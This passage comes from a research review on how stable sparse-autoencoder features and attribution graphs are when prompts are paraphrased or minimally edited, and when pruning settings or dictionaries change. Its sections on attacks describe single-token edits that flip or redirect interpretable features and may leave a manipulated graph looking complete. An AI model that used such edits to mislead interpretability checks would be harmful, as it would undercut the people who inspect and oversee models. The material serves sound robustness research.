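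The closest equivalent of the image attacks would therefore make few edits, preserve the meaning, and keep the probabilities for the next token nearly the same. The model's internal activations might still change, so a researcher would also have to measure them, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for saliency maps.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) shows how much the type of edit matters. Mei and Ma made several kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and compared the active features of 27 SAEs from eight language models. They read the features at the end of a phrase that every version of the prompt contained. One prompt was about a woman named Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert. The table lists the average Jaccard index between the features active before and after each type of change.

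| Type of change | Example | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a minor word | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 0.78 |
| Adding punctuation | a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Adding an instruction about the response | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | a remark about an office window | 0.38 |
| Adding a format label | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Adding a distracting task | a note to ignore something unrelated | 0.36 |

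Adding a comma altered more features than changing a name did, although a reader would probably consider the comma the smaller change. Mei and Ma did not keep the model's output fixed, so these figures don't separate changes in the explanation from changes in what the model was doing.

Two of their other results suggest that much of the change was systematic. They selected features that had repeatedly moved in the same direction under one type of edit, then tested them on new edits of that type. The features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool of strongly responding ones. They also blocked the small model Pythia-70M from attending to added sentences, which removed over 90% of the typical response in the selected features. In that model, the features changed mainly because the model attended to the extra text.

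### Could smoothing help?

A researcher could adapt SmoothGrad to graphs by adding noise to the token embeddings in many copies of a prompt and averaging the edges. In the threshold example, suppose the noise makes the feature's pre-activation normally distributed around its noise-free value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The feature would then be active in 58% of the copies before the change and 42% after it. Its average activation would fall from 0.63 to 0.45, whereas without noise its activation falls from 1.02 to zero.

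The averaged edges would still add up to the average pre-activation of their target, because each copy's edges add up exactly to the target's pre-activation in that copy. But the averaged graph would contain features that are active in only some copies, and it would not describe the model's computation on any one prompt. The noisy embeddings would also not correspond to real text, so the transcoders would probably reconstruct the MLP outputs less well and leave larger error nodes.

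The equivalent of Dombrowski and colleagues' β-smoothing for a graph would be to replace each feature's threshold with a gradual rise. But this would leave every feature slightly active, and attribution graphs depend on nearly all features being exactly zero. In the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about 235 of the 30 million features are active on a typical token. Smoothing enough to remove the jumps could leave the graph with far too many nodes to read.

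Another approach is to vary the text itself. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this for circuits derived from a whole set of examples. They randomly delete examples from the set, run a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then keep only the components that appear in nearly every run. In their vision experiments, each example has a 60% chance of deletion, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs.

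This gives a guarantee as well as a more stable average. If someone changes one example in the set, a random deletion removes that example 60% of the time, and the remaining data is then the same as it would have been without the change. The change can affect at most 40% of runs, so a component that appeared in over 95% of them would still appear in over 55%, which is a majority. If someone changes two examples, deletion removes both only 36% of the time, and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, the number of changes it covers is

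r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required proportion of runs and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Anani and colleagues state the guarantee with 99.9% confidence, to allow for the limited number of runs.

On three tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. These circuits connect parts of the model rather than sparse features. More importantly, they describe a behaviour across many prompts, while an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Deleting 60% of the words in one prompt would usually destroy its meaning. Paraphrases would be a better substitute, and the final graph would keep only features that appear for nearly all of them. But the twelve "during" prompts suggest that few features might survive if the wording varied too much, so related features might need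 to be grouped first.

### Attacks on sparse features

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on small changes to text. It tests SAEs on Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAEs use TopK, so features in both can drop abruptly to zero.

Li and colleagues picked 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model, dictionary and dataset. The texts were prompts, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. The researchers added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the last token, where the model should have gathered information about the whole sentence.

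Their overlap measure is calculated by listing the k most active features for each of two texts and taking the percentage that appear in both lists, where k is the number of features active on the unrelated text in the pair. An overlap of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.54, and an overlap of 25% corresponds to 0.14.

Li and colleagues then used an automated search to find single-token changes that altered the features as much as possible. They attacked every position in the text separately and also tried adding a token at the end. On average, overlap with the original text's features fell to roughly 20% to 30%. An attacker who could choose the most vulnerable position would presumably reduce the overlap further.

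They also tried to make one text's features resemble those of an unrelated text, the equivalent of making a dog's saliency map look like a cat's. Changing a single token could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, "Federated sales decline in August" shared 27% of its top features with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" raised this to 61%.

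Other attacks tried to switch individual features on or off. In the main experiment, on a late layer of the larger Gemma model, the attacks could manipulate more than 60% of the selected features, and attempts to switch features off succeeded about 90% of the time. But the attacks consistently failed to activate the features that Li and colleagues had selected for having the lowest values on the original text, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

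Features with clear meanings were vulnerable too. One feature on Neuronpedia responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Li and colleagues changed "several times" to "Mesozoic times" in a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, and the feature no longer activated on "hurled". In an attribution graph, losing such a feature could remove a readable step from the explanation.

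A test with synonyms is more relevant to ordinary use, because most users will never type "Mesozoic times". Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and did not search for harmful replacements. The table gives the average overlap with the original.

| Model | Dictionary size | Overlap after a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
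| Gemma-2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

About 30% of the top features changed, but none of the individually selected features, which were the five with the highest or lowest values for each text, switched on or off. This fits the derivation, in which small changes remove features near their thresholds and leave the strongest ones active. The support is only indirect, because Li and colleagues did not report how close the changed features had been to their thresholds.

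For both Gemma models, overlap was slightly lower with the larger dictionary. This may be because larger dictionaries split general features into more specific ones, so a synonym is more likely to activate a different feature. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar trend in the "during" prompts, where features became less general as the dictionary grew. However, the differences in the synonym test are under three percentage points and come from only two comparisons.

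Mei and Ma's Jaccard index of 0.78 for replaced words equals an overlap of about 87% if the two lists are the same length. That is considerably higher than Li and colleagues' figures, even though swapping "Maya" for "Olivia" changes the meaning more than a synonym would. The experiments used different models, texts and token positions, so neither result is a general estimate of how stable features are.

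### Did the features change, or did the model?

Li and colleagues argue that their attacks changed the features without notably affecting the model's own activations. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations. They trained one probe per dataset to detect whether a prompt was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was positive, or a sentence was about art or the humanities. Under attack, the proportion of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

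This shows that one broad concept per dataset survived, but not that the activations stayed the same. A linear probe measures a single direction, so changes at right angles to it don't affect its score. Suppose a probe reads the first number in an activation vector and an attack changes the vector from (3, 4) to (3, −4). The probe's score stays at 3, although the vector now points in a very different direction. A feature that reads the second number and has a threshold of 1 would correctly switch off.

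Li and colleagues' examples suggest that changes like this occurred. When they replaced "to" with "mycelium" in the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", one feature dropped from fourth most active to 1,247th. A feature ranked fourth is unlikely to be just above its threshold. Because an SAE's encoder is fixed, the feature's pre-activation could fall only if the model's activations changed along the feature's encoder direction.

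The results for different layers support the same conclusion. Attacks that aimed only to disrupt the original features became more effective in deeper layers. Li and colleagues attribute this trend to the model rather than the SAEs, and suggest that small changes in the input can cause disproportionately large changes in the model's activations. If so, the features may have accurately reflected what happened inside the model.

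They also asked the models to summarize the original and altered texts, and compared the summaries by eye. The summaries rarely mentioned the inserted tokens but sometimes differed in other ways. Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, these attacks did not have to keep the model's output fixed. The experiment therefore shows that one token can greatly change which features are active, but not how much of that change is a fault in the explanation. Comparing the change in the features with the change in the activations, as in Agarwal and colleagues' relative representation stability, would help to determine this.

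### From features to graphs

Li and colleagues suggest that transcoders probably share the weakness, because transcoder training does not reward robustness either, but they did not test any transcoders. The derivation gives this conjecture some support, because transcoders have the same kind of encoder and activation function as SAEs, so the same types of change can switch their features on or off. However, a graph would not necessarily change as much as the lists of SAE features did.

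One reason is that those lists rank features by activation, while a graph keeps the ones with the most influence on the output. If most of the features that a synonym replaces have little influence, pruning would have removed them anyway. But a weakly active feature can still have a lot of influence if its virtual weights are large.

Another reason is that a graph covers every token position. The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so changing the tenth word can't affect the features at the first nine. Those nodes keep their activations, and the edges between them keep their weights, although their influence on the output may change. Li and colleagues measured features only at the end of the text, a position that follows every edit, so all of those features could change. But a graph covers many layers and a change can accumulate across them, so the figures for a single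 layer could also understate the effect.

A limited search found no published attack that tries to change a whole attribution graph while keeping the model's output fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes the nearest case, in which adding a harmful instruction to a harmless request greatly reduced the number of nodes in the graph but left the predicted next token unchanged. However, the added instruction was meant to manipulate the model, not the graph, and adding a whole instruction is not a small change.

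An attack on a graph might leave traces that an attack on a saliency map does not. If it pushed features below their thresholds, the error nodes would grow, and a reader could see that the graph explained less than usual. Unusual tokens such as "mycelium" might have the same effect, since transcoders reconstruct unfamiliar text poorly. But if an attack replaced readable features with other readable ones, as the edit to the "Federated" headline partly did, the error nodes might stay small and the graph could look as complete as before.

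## How much do graphs change across paraphrases and nearby prompts?

Most people who read attribution graphs trace one prompt and want to know whether the explanation would hold if they had phrased it differently. An ideal test would reword a prompt in several ways, keep only the versions for which the model gives the same answer with about the same probability, and compare the graphs. No published test of feature-level graphs seems to do all of this. The existing tests also change something else, such as the model's answer, the topic of the prompt or the quantity that the graph explains.

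### Matching nodes between prompts

Each feature node belongs to one token position, and rewording a prompt moves the words, so few nodes match exactly between the two graphs. Suppose a feature for Texas is active on "Dallas" in both "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "Dallas is in a state whose capital is". "Dallas" is the seventh word in the first prompt and the first word in the second, so under a strict comparison the feature counts as two different nodes.

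Ignoring positions fixes this, but then a feature that goes from being active on three words to just one looks unchanged. An even looser comparison matches features by role, so a feature for Dallas in one graph can correspond to a feature for Texan cities in another.

The measured overlap between two graphs can depend more on how nodes are matched than on how the prompt is reworded. Suppose two graphs of 10 nodes each have six features in common, two of them at the same position. Among the remaining features, two in each graph have a counterpart in the other with the same role. The overlap is two nodes out of 10 if matches must have the same feature and position, six if they only need the same feature, and eight if different features with the same role also count.

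| What has to match | Nodes in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and position | 2 | 0.11 |
| Feature | 6 | 0.43 |
| Role | 8 | 0.67 |

### Adding one word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to the end of questions from the standard benchmarks ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects). The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or negative, in three degrees from "silly" to strong profanity. They traced feature-level graphs in the small models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

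For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied between versions. They called the quarter of features that varied least "core" nodes and the quarter that varied most "variant" nodes. The table gives the average size of the change from the original question, with randomly chosen nodes for comparison.

| Nodes | Change in activation | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41% | 40% |
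| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Variant | 202% | 49% |

The order in the activation column is partly a result of how the features were sorted. When features are sorted by how much their activation varies, the most variable group will tend to show the largest change in activation even if all the variation is noise. The influence column is a fairer test because influence wasn't used in the sorting, although a feature's influence does depend on its activation. In that column, the gap between core and variant nodes is only nine percentage points. On MMLU the order reverses, with an average change of 44% for core nodes and about 20% for variant nodes.

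The percentages also make the variant nodes look more volatile than they were, because their activation started low. On ARC-Easy, strong profanity raised their average activation from 0.051 to 0.134, an increase of 163%. The core nodes' average fell from 0.280 to 0.172, a decrease of only 39% but a larger absolute change. The core nodes also changed more in absolute terms for every other type of word and on the other two benchmarks.

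All these shifts were small compared with the variation between individual measurements. Cohen's d, which divides an average change by the spread of the values, never exceeded 0.11. For random and mildly negative words, the changes in the core nodes were not statistically significant on any benchmark.

It is also unclear why the core nodes lost activation. A word added at the end can't change the activations of features at earlier positions, so the loss must have another source. Shimgekar and colleagues capped the graph at 1,024 features, so some features may have dropped out, or rescaling the activations within each graph may have lowered their values. An added word can still change how much influence the earlier features have, because the model then predicts its answer from a different position.

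A good explanation should show some of the change. Shimgekar and colleagues list three example questions edited to end in "banana". For all three, the most active feature in Gemma-2-2B for that edit was the same one, a feature for "banana" and "monkey". A graph that omitted it would be missing part of what the model was processing.

The models' answers often changed too, which is a larger problem. A random word lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B from 26% to 15% and that of Llama-3.2-1B from 15% to 10%, while Qwen3-1.7B stayed at 28%. Accuracy understates how many answers changed, because one wrong answer can replace another, and all three models got more than 70% of the original questions wrong.

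The scores were low partly because the models had to answer in a single token, even when the question needed several steps of arithmetic. Shimgekar and colleagues separately tested accuracy on seven models, including two they also traced, and allowed full written answers. In that test, the added words had smaller and mostly insignificant effects.

The averages combine graphs for changed and unchanged answers, so they can't distinguish unstable explanations from an unstable model. When the answer changes, the new graph explains a different token, because tracing starts from the model's most likely output tokens.

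### Changing the target or the topic

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for the same prompt, which gives a way to estimate how much a graph depends on the target it explains. One graph explained the next token, as usual, and the other explained the score of a linear probe trained to detect a concept. They did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

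For toxicity, an average of about 166 nodes appeared in both graphs, 190 only in the probe's graph and 347 only in the token's graph, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.24. The index for the other three concepts ranges from 0.23 to 0.29. The two graphs shared only about a quarter of their nodes even though the prompt and the model's activations were identical.

The nodes that differed between the graphs affected the model's outputs. Switching off the nodes found only in the token's graph changed the predicted token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely moved the probe's score. When the nodes found only in the toxicity probe's graph were switched off, the probe's score fell from 103 to 41 and the predicted token never changed. The effects overlapped more for truthfulness, where switching off the nodes found only in the probe's graph changed the token in 25% of cases. Two possible answers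 to one question are presumably more similar targets than a token and a concept, so fewer nodes may differ when only the answer changes.

Palit and colleagues also compared graphs across prompts, keeping the probe as the target. They used 100 prompts per concept, which were different texts on different subjects (film reviews for sentiment, for instance) rather than paraphrases. They used a regression to predict the probe's score on each prompt from which features were in its graph. The best predictors appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. They describe the result as a shared core of features and a periphery that varies from prompt to prompt.

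The core is less uniform than the name suggests:

- For toxicity, two features for insults and swear words were each in about half the graphs.
- For sentiment, one feature was in 87 of 100 graphs, but it was active on positive and negative reviews alike and seems to mark the language of film reviews.
- For reasoning, one feature was in 71 graphs and in none of those for simple factual questions. It responds to either/or phrases such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect how the questions were worded.
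- For truthfulness, several of the most informative features were in only 14 to 21 graphs.

A feature can therefore be far more common than average and still be missing from most graphs. If a random feature appears in 3% of graphs, one that appears six times as often is in only 18%.

The selection method also favours recurring features, because a feature that appears in only one or two graphs out of 100 adds little to a regression. A feature that appears in every graph adds nothing, since it can't distinguish one prompt from another, so the most stable features may be missing from this core. Choosing the features on half of the prompts and counting them on the other half would give a better estimate.

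Palit and colleagues report a much higher Jaccard index, about 0.9, between graphs that explain the probe at neighbouring layers on one prompt, but this does not measure agreement between prompts. Their graphs for truthfulness and for reasoning had an average index below 0.07 at every pair of layers, although the two concepts are closely related.

### Reading a feature on several prompts

A reader who has seen a node on only one prompt can misinterpret it, even if the node recurs across prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature is active only on the final word, so it looks like a detector for "is".

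Birardi and Paulo then measured the feature on five related prompts written by a language model. It did not activate on several other uses of "is", but it did activate on "as" and "the". Its activation was 3.6 on the original prompt and peaked at 63 on "the" directly before "capital". They conclude that the feature promotes "capital" as the next word. Two activations fit this less well, 26 on an "is" before "Austin" and 21 on a "the" before "seat of government", although "capital" or "the capital" would have been a natural continuation in both places.

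If the feature were in every graph, a comparison of nodes would count it as perfectly stable, even though a reader who had labelled it "is" would have misread it every time.

Birardi and Paulo turned the procedure into a set of rules that check whether a feature peaks on the same word in every prompt, on several related words, on no word in particular, or on function words near a particular content word. Features with the same role and name form a group, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". For the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. People had previously sorted 21 features for the same prompt into five groups by hand.

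They tested the groups of features by swapping them between prompts. For example, to make the model name Minnesota's capital when asked about a city in Indiana, they suppressed the features grouped under Indiana and its capital. They then amplified the features that had been grouped under Minnesota and its capital in the graph for a prompt about a Minnesotan city. Attention, which is fixed in the graph, was free to change. A swap counted as a success if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

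One control used random features, matched to the real groups in number and layer. The other used the most influential features regardless of group, matched in total influence. The table lists the percentage of swaps that succeeded.

| Domain | Pairs | Best of seven combinations for each pair | Best single combination | All three groups | Random control | Influence control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
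| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The "best of seven" figures, Birardi and Paulo's main result, are generous. Each prompt has three kinds of group, one for the thing it names (a city), one for the intermediate step (the state) and one for the answer (the capital). These can be used alone or together, which gives seven options. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any of the seven worked, and if none did, they tried other amplification strengths. The random control had the same search over strengths, but only three sets of features.

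The next two columns apply one combination to every pair at one fixed strength. Comparing them with the controls puts the real groups at a disadvantage, because the controls still use their search. For state capitals, the real groups still do far better, at 31.5% or 43.6% against 0.7% and 4.2% for the controls. For books, using all three groups works for 5 of 90 pairs, which is hardly better than the influence control. For painters, no single combination beats that control.

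Including the group of features for the thing named in the prompt usually made a swap less successful. For books, swapping the features for the book and the author succeeded 66.7% of the time, but adding the features for the character cut this to 5.6%. Groups nearer the answer seem to transfer between prompts much better than groups tied to what the model has just read.

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones in the only case where both exist. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, swaps succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. But the default procedure amplified features by a factor of 20, so a success shows that a group can push the model towards an answer on another prompt, not that it has the same effect there at normal strength.

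### The same question in several languages

Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase because it changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", their rules for grouping features produced incoherent groups. The rules relied on a list of English function words, and the groups were incoherent until French ones were added. The problem was in the grouping rules rather than in the graph.

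*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared graphs for the same question in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "small". Its answers used different output tokens in each language but had the same meaning.

The three graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and opposites, shared between the languages, led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. The graphs cover only one question, and their features were grouped by hand, so they show that a mechanism can stay the same when a prompt is translated but not how often it does.

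A second comparison covered more text but used active features instead of graphs. For paragraphs on many topics and their translations, it measured the overlap (Jaccard index) between the sets of features active anywhere in each version, for each pair of languages. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

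In a graph, the nodes closest to the input words and the output word would therefore change the most between languages. But the measure ignores position and influence, and a whole paragraph activates many features that pruning would remove, so it can't be used to estimate how much two pruned graphs would overlap.

### Rewording an instruction

The most direct test of paraphrases uses component-level circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) studies language models that grade text from 1 to 5. Its method scores an edge between two attention heads or MLP blocks by multiplying a gradient by the difference in the sending component's activation between two contrasting inputs. This is close to gradient times input, with the second input as the baseline. Unlike an attribution graph, each circuit combines scores from more than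 a hundred prompt pairs.

They traced each circuit again after two kinds of edit to the prompt. The milder edit rewords the instruction. For example, a question asking how grammatical a sentence is on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes a command to rate it on that scale. The stronger edit also rephrases the question and renames the labels, so that "Sentence:" becomes "Input:".

As a baseline, Feldhus and colleagues split the original data into two random halves and compared the circuits from the two halves. The table gives the Jaccard index for the 100 highest-scoring edges.

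| Model | Task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity of sentences | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logical inference | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity of sentences | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Logical inference | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
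| Average | | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The averages, 0.62 and 0.65, support this, but individual rows differ in both directions. The comparison also probably understates the effect of rewording. Resampling compares circuits from two halves of the data, which are noisier because each uses half as many examples. The two halves also contain different examples, while the reworded prompts contain the same examples as the originals.

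Renaming the labels had a larger effect, reducing the average to 0.42. Feldhus and colleagues put the further loss at 10 to 25 points, but some of their results fall outside that range. In circuits of only 50 edges, the loss from renaming was zero for Gemma-3-12B on sentence similarity and 44 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task. Circuits for different judging tasks overlap by 0.24 to 0.49, so changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and rephrasing a question can alter a circuit about as much as giving the model another task. This is probably because models collect information at fixed landmarks in a prompt, including the labels.

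Nodes held up better than edges. The average overlap between the nodes of these circuits was 0.69 after rewording and 0.58 after renaming.

The results of the paraphrase test include the overlap of circuits but not how often the ratings changed. The ratings may well have changed, because the models' judgements were sensitive to the form of the request. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

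A feature-level graph of a single prompt would probably change more than these circuits did. It isn't averaged over examples, so accidents of wording aren't smoothed out. Its nodes also come from a much larger pool. Models of this size have several hundred attention heads and MLP blocks, whereas the cross-layer dictionary that Birardi and Paulo used for Gemma-2-2B has about 2.5 million features, and many of them have similar features that could replace them.

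Feldhus and colleagues inspected some transcoder features in the MLP blocks of their Gemma-3-12B circuits but did not build a graph. In later layers, most of the top features were active on every prompt and indicated that a number would come next. A smaller set depended on the rating. One of these, for example, was more active on ungrammatical sentences. As with the film-review feature, the features that recurred most reliably reflected what the prompts had in common, in this case the answer format.

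### Which parts of a graph recur?

Only some nodes recur across prompts. The features most likely to recur are strongly active ones, which also survived synonym replacement in Li and colleagues' experiments, and ones that respond to something all the prompts share, such as a topic, register or answer format. A common feature is therefore not necessarily central to the answer, which may be determined by a feature specific to one prompt.

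Edges should recur less often than nodes, because an edge can recur only if both of its nodes do. If each node had an independent 80% chance of reappearing, both nodes would reappear for only 64% of edges. In the judge circuits, edges did recur less often than nodes, though somewhat more often than independence would predict. There is no comparable measurement for edges between sparse features. The formula for an edge suggests that edges passing through attention are the most likely to change, because rewording a prompt changes which tokens the attention heads attend to.

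The evidence for consistency across prompts is strongest for groups of features. Both the swaps between states and the comparison of languages suggest that a model can use groups with matching roles on different prompts, even when the features in them differ. Some of this agreement comes from the looser standard of matching, which raised the index from 0.11 to 0.67 in the example of 10-node graphs without any change in the graphs. The swaps are stronger evidence than overlap because a badly chosen group would fail to redirect the model. But the swaps worked well only in some domains, all of which involved recalling a fact in two steps.

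The influence of a set of nodes can also change. In Shimgekar and colleagues' data, core and variant groups each contain a quarter of the nodes, so their average influences can be compared directly. On the original ARC-Easy questions, the core nodes supplied 80% of the two groups' combined influence. When a word was added, they supplied between 64% and 72%. Their share fell from 86% to as little as 57% on one of the other two benchmarks, and from 75% to as little as 53% on the other. The core nodes remained the more influential group in every condition, so the groups' ranking was more stable than their shares of influence.

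## How much would a graph change anyway, and does a changed graph mean a changed computation?

Suppose the graphs for two wordings of a question have a Jaccard index of 0.4. Whether that is low depends on how much the graphs from two analyses of the same wording would overlap. If those graphs also overlap by about 0.4, the rewording had no measurable effect, but if they overlap by 0.9, it had a large one. The noise floor is how much an explanation changes when only the random seed, the data sample or the analyst's settings change. For the judge circuits, the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the data measured this noise, and the average overlap after rewording was barely lower.

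Two circuits also overlap somewhat by chance, especially if they are large. If each keeps a fraction p of the same set of edges, chosen at random, their expected Jaccard index is about p / (2 − p). That is 0.18 for circuits that keep 30% of the edges and 0.015 for circuits that keep 3%, so an index of 0.2 would be close to chance for the larger circuits but far above it for the smaller ones.

Running the same software twice on the same prompt, with the same dictionary and settings, gives the same attribution graph apart from rounding errors. The graph's noise floor comes from choices that could reasonably have been different, such as how strictly to prune and which dictionary to use.

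### Pruning one graph in different ways

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much an attribution graph depends on its pruning thresholds. For each of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B, Parekh computed one graph from cross-layer transcoder features and pruned it in nine ways. On average, two pruned versions of the same graph had a Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, even though they came from the same prompt, dictionary and edge weights.

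Two analysts would probably agree more than this, because Parekh deliberately chose settings that differ. If one setting is stricter on both nodes and edges, its graph lies inside the other, and the edges they share are those of the smaller graph. Parekh avoided this by making each setting stricter on one and looser on the other. For example, one setting kept nodes covering 60% of the influence and edges covering 99%, while another kept nodes covering 90% and edges covering 95%. The usual values are about 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

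Most of the disagreement involved weak edges. Parekh scored each edge by the fraction of pruned versions that contained it, and called the edges found in every version the core. The core had about one-fortieth as many edges as the set found in at least one version, but it carried 81% of the unpruned graph's total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama.

An overlap measure that counts every edge equally can't show whether two graphs differ only in their weak edges. Suppose two graphs have four edges each. They share two, with weights of 50 and 30, and the other two in each graph have a weight of 2 each. Their Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which divides the weight of the shared edges by the weight of all edges in the two graphs, counting shared edges once, gives 80/88, or 0.91.

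One of Parekh's comparisons casts some doubt on whether the core carries 81% of the weight. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the core did no better than an equal number of edges drawn at random from all the versions. A random fortieth of the edges should carry roughly a fortieth of the weight, so this result is hard to reconcile with the 81% figure unless the comparison used a different score.

An experiment on the model provides better evidence that the core matters. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt that had a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared in any version. Nodes chosen to match the core's influence shifted it by only 1.6. They did worse than random nodes, which is surprising because Ameisen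 and colleagues had found that influence predicts a node's effect.

All the prompts were short and factual, such as questions about capitals and simple arithmetic, and both models have only one to two billion parameters. The core might account for a smaller share of the weight on a task whose computation is spread over more features.

### Training another dictionary

Using the same pruning thresholds for both prompts removes most of the noise from pruning, but the dictionary still comes from one training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the dictionary would change with another run. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

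The features of two SAEs come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs items one to one to maximize their average similarity. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

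Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted well where it would activate. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others.

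The 30% figure comes from one large TopK SAE, and the proportion also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Overlap was also higher for SAEs with ReLU activations and a standard sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared.

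Such a proportion would make node-by-node comparison of attribution graphs from different dictionaries nearly meaningless. Suppose two dictionaries each give a graph of 100 nodes for the same prompt, and 30 nodes in each have a counterpart in the other. The Jaccard index is 30/170, or 0.18. If the nodes with counterparts are spread at random, both ends of an edge have counterparts 9% of the time, and the index for edges is about 0.05. An analyst who compared the graph of one prompt from the first dictionary with the graph of a paraphrase from the second would see two almost unrelated graphs, even if the model had performed exactly the same computation on both prompts.

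These calculations could overstate how much a graph would change. Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs rather than transcoders, and they counted every feature in the dictionary, while a graph contains only the features that are influential on one prompt. Features that activated very often tended to be shared and very rare ones tended not to be, with many exceptions.

Some apparent losses may also come from how an SAE selects its active features. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with different seeds and translated graphs from one seed's features into another's. Much of each graph disappeared when only the features that the second SAE had selected were counted. The second SAE could represent the missing part, but on features that fell just below the cutoff for selection.

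Comparing two prompts within one dictionary avoids the matching problem, because feature 4,012 is the same feature in both graphs, but the result still depends on the dictionary. If one dictionary has separate features for "big" and "large" while another has a single feature for both, swapping the words will change the graph more in the first dictionary. A researcher could check for this by computing the Jaccard index between the two prompts' graphs in each dictionary and seeing whether the two indices agree, which doesn't require matching features between dictionaries.

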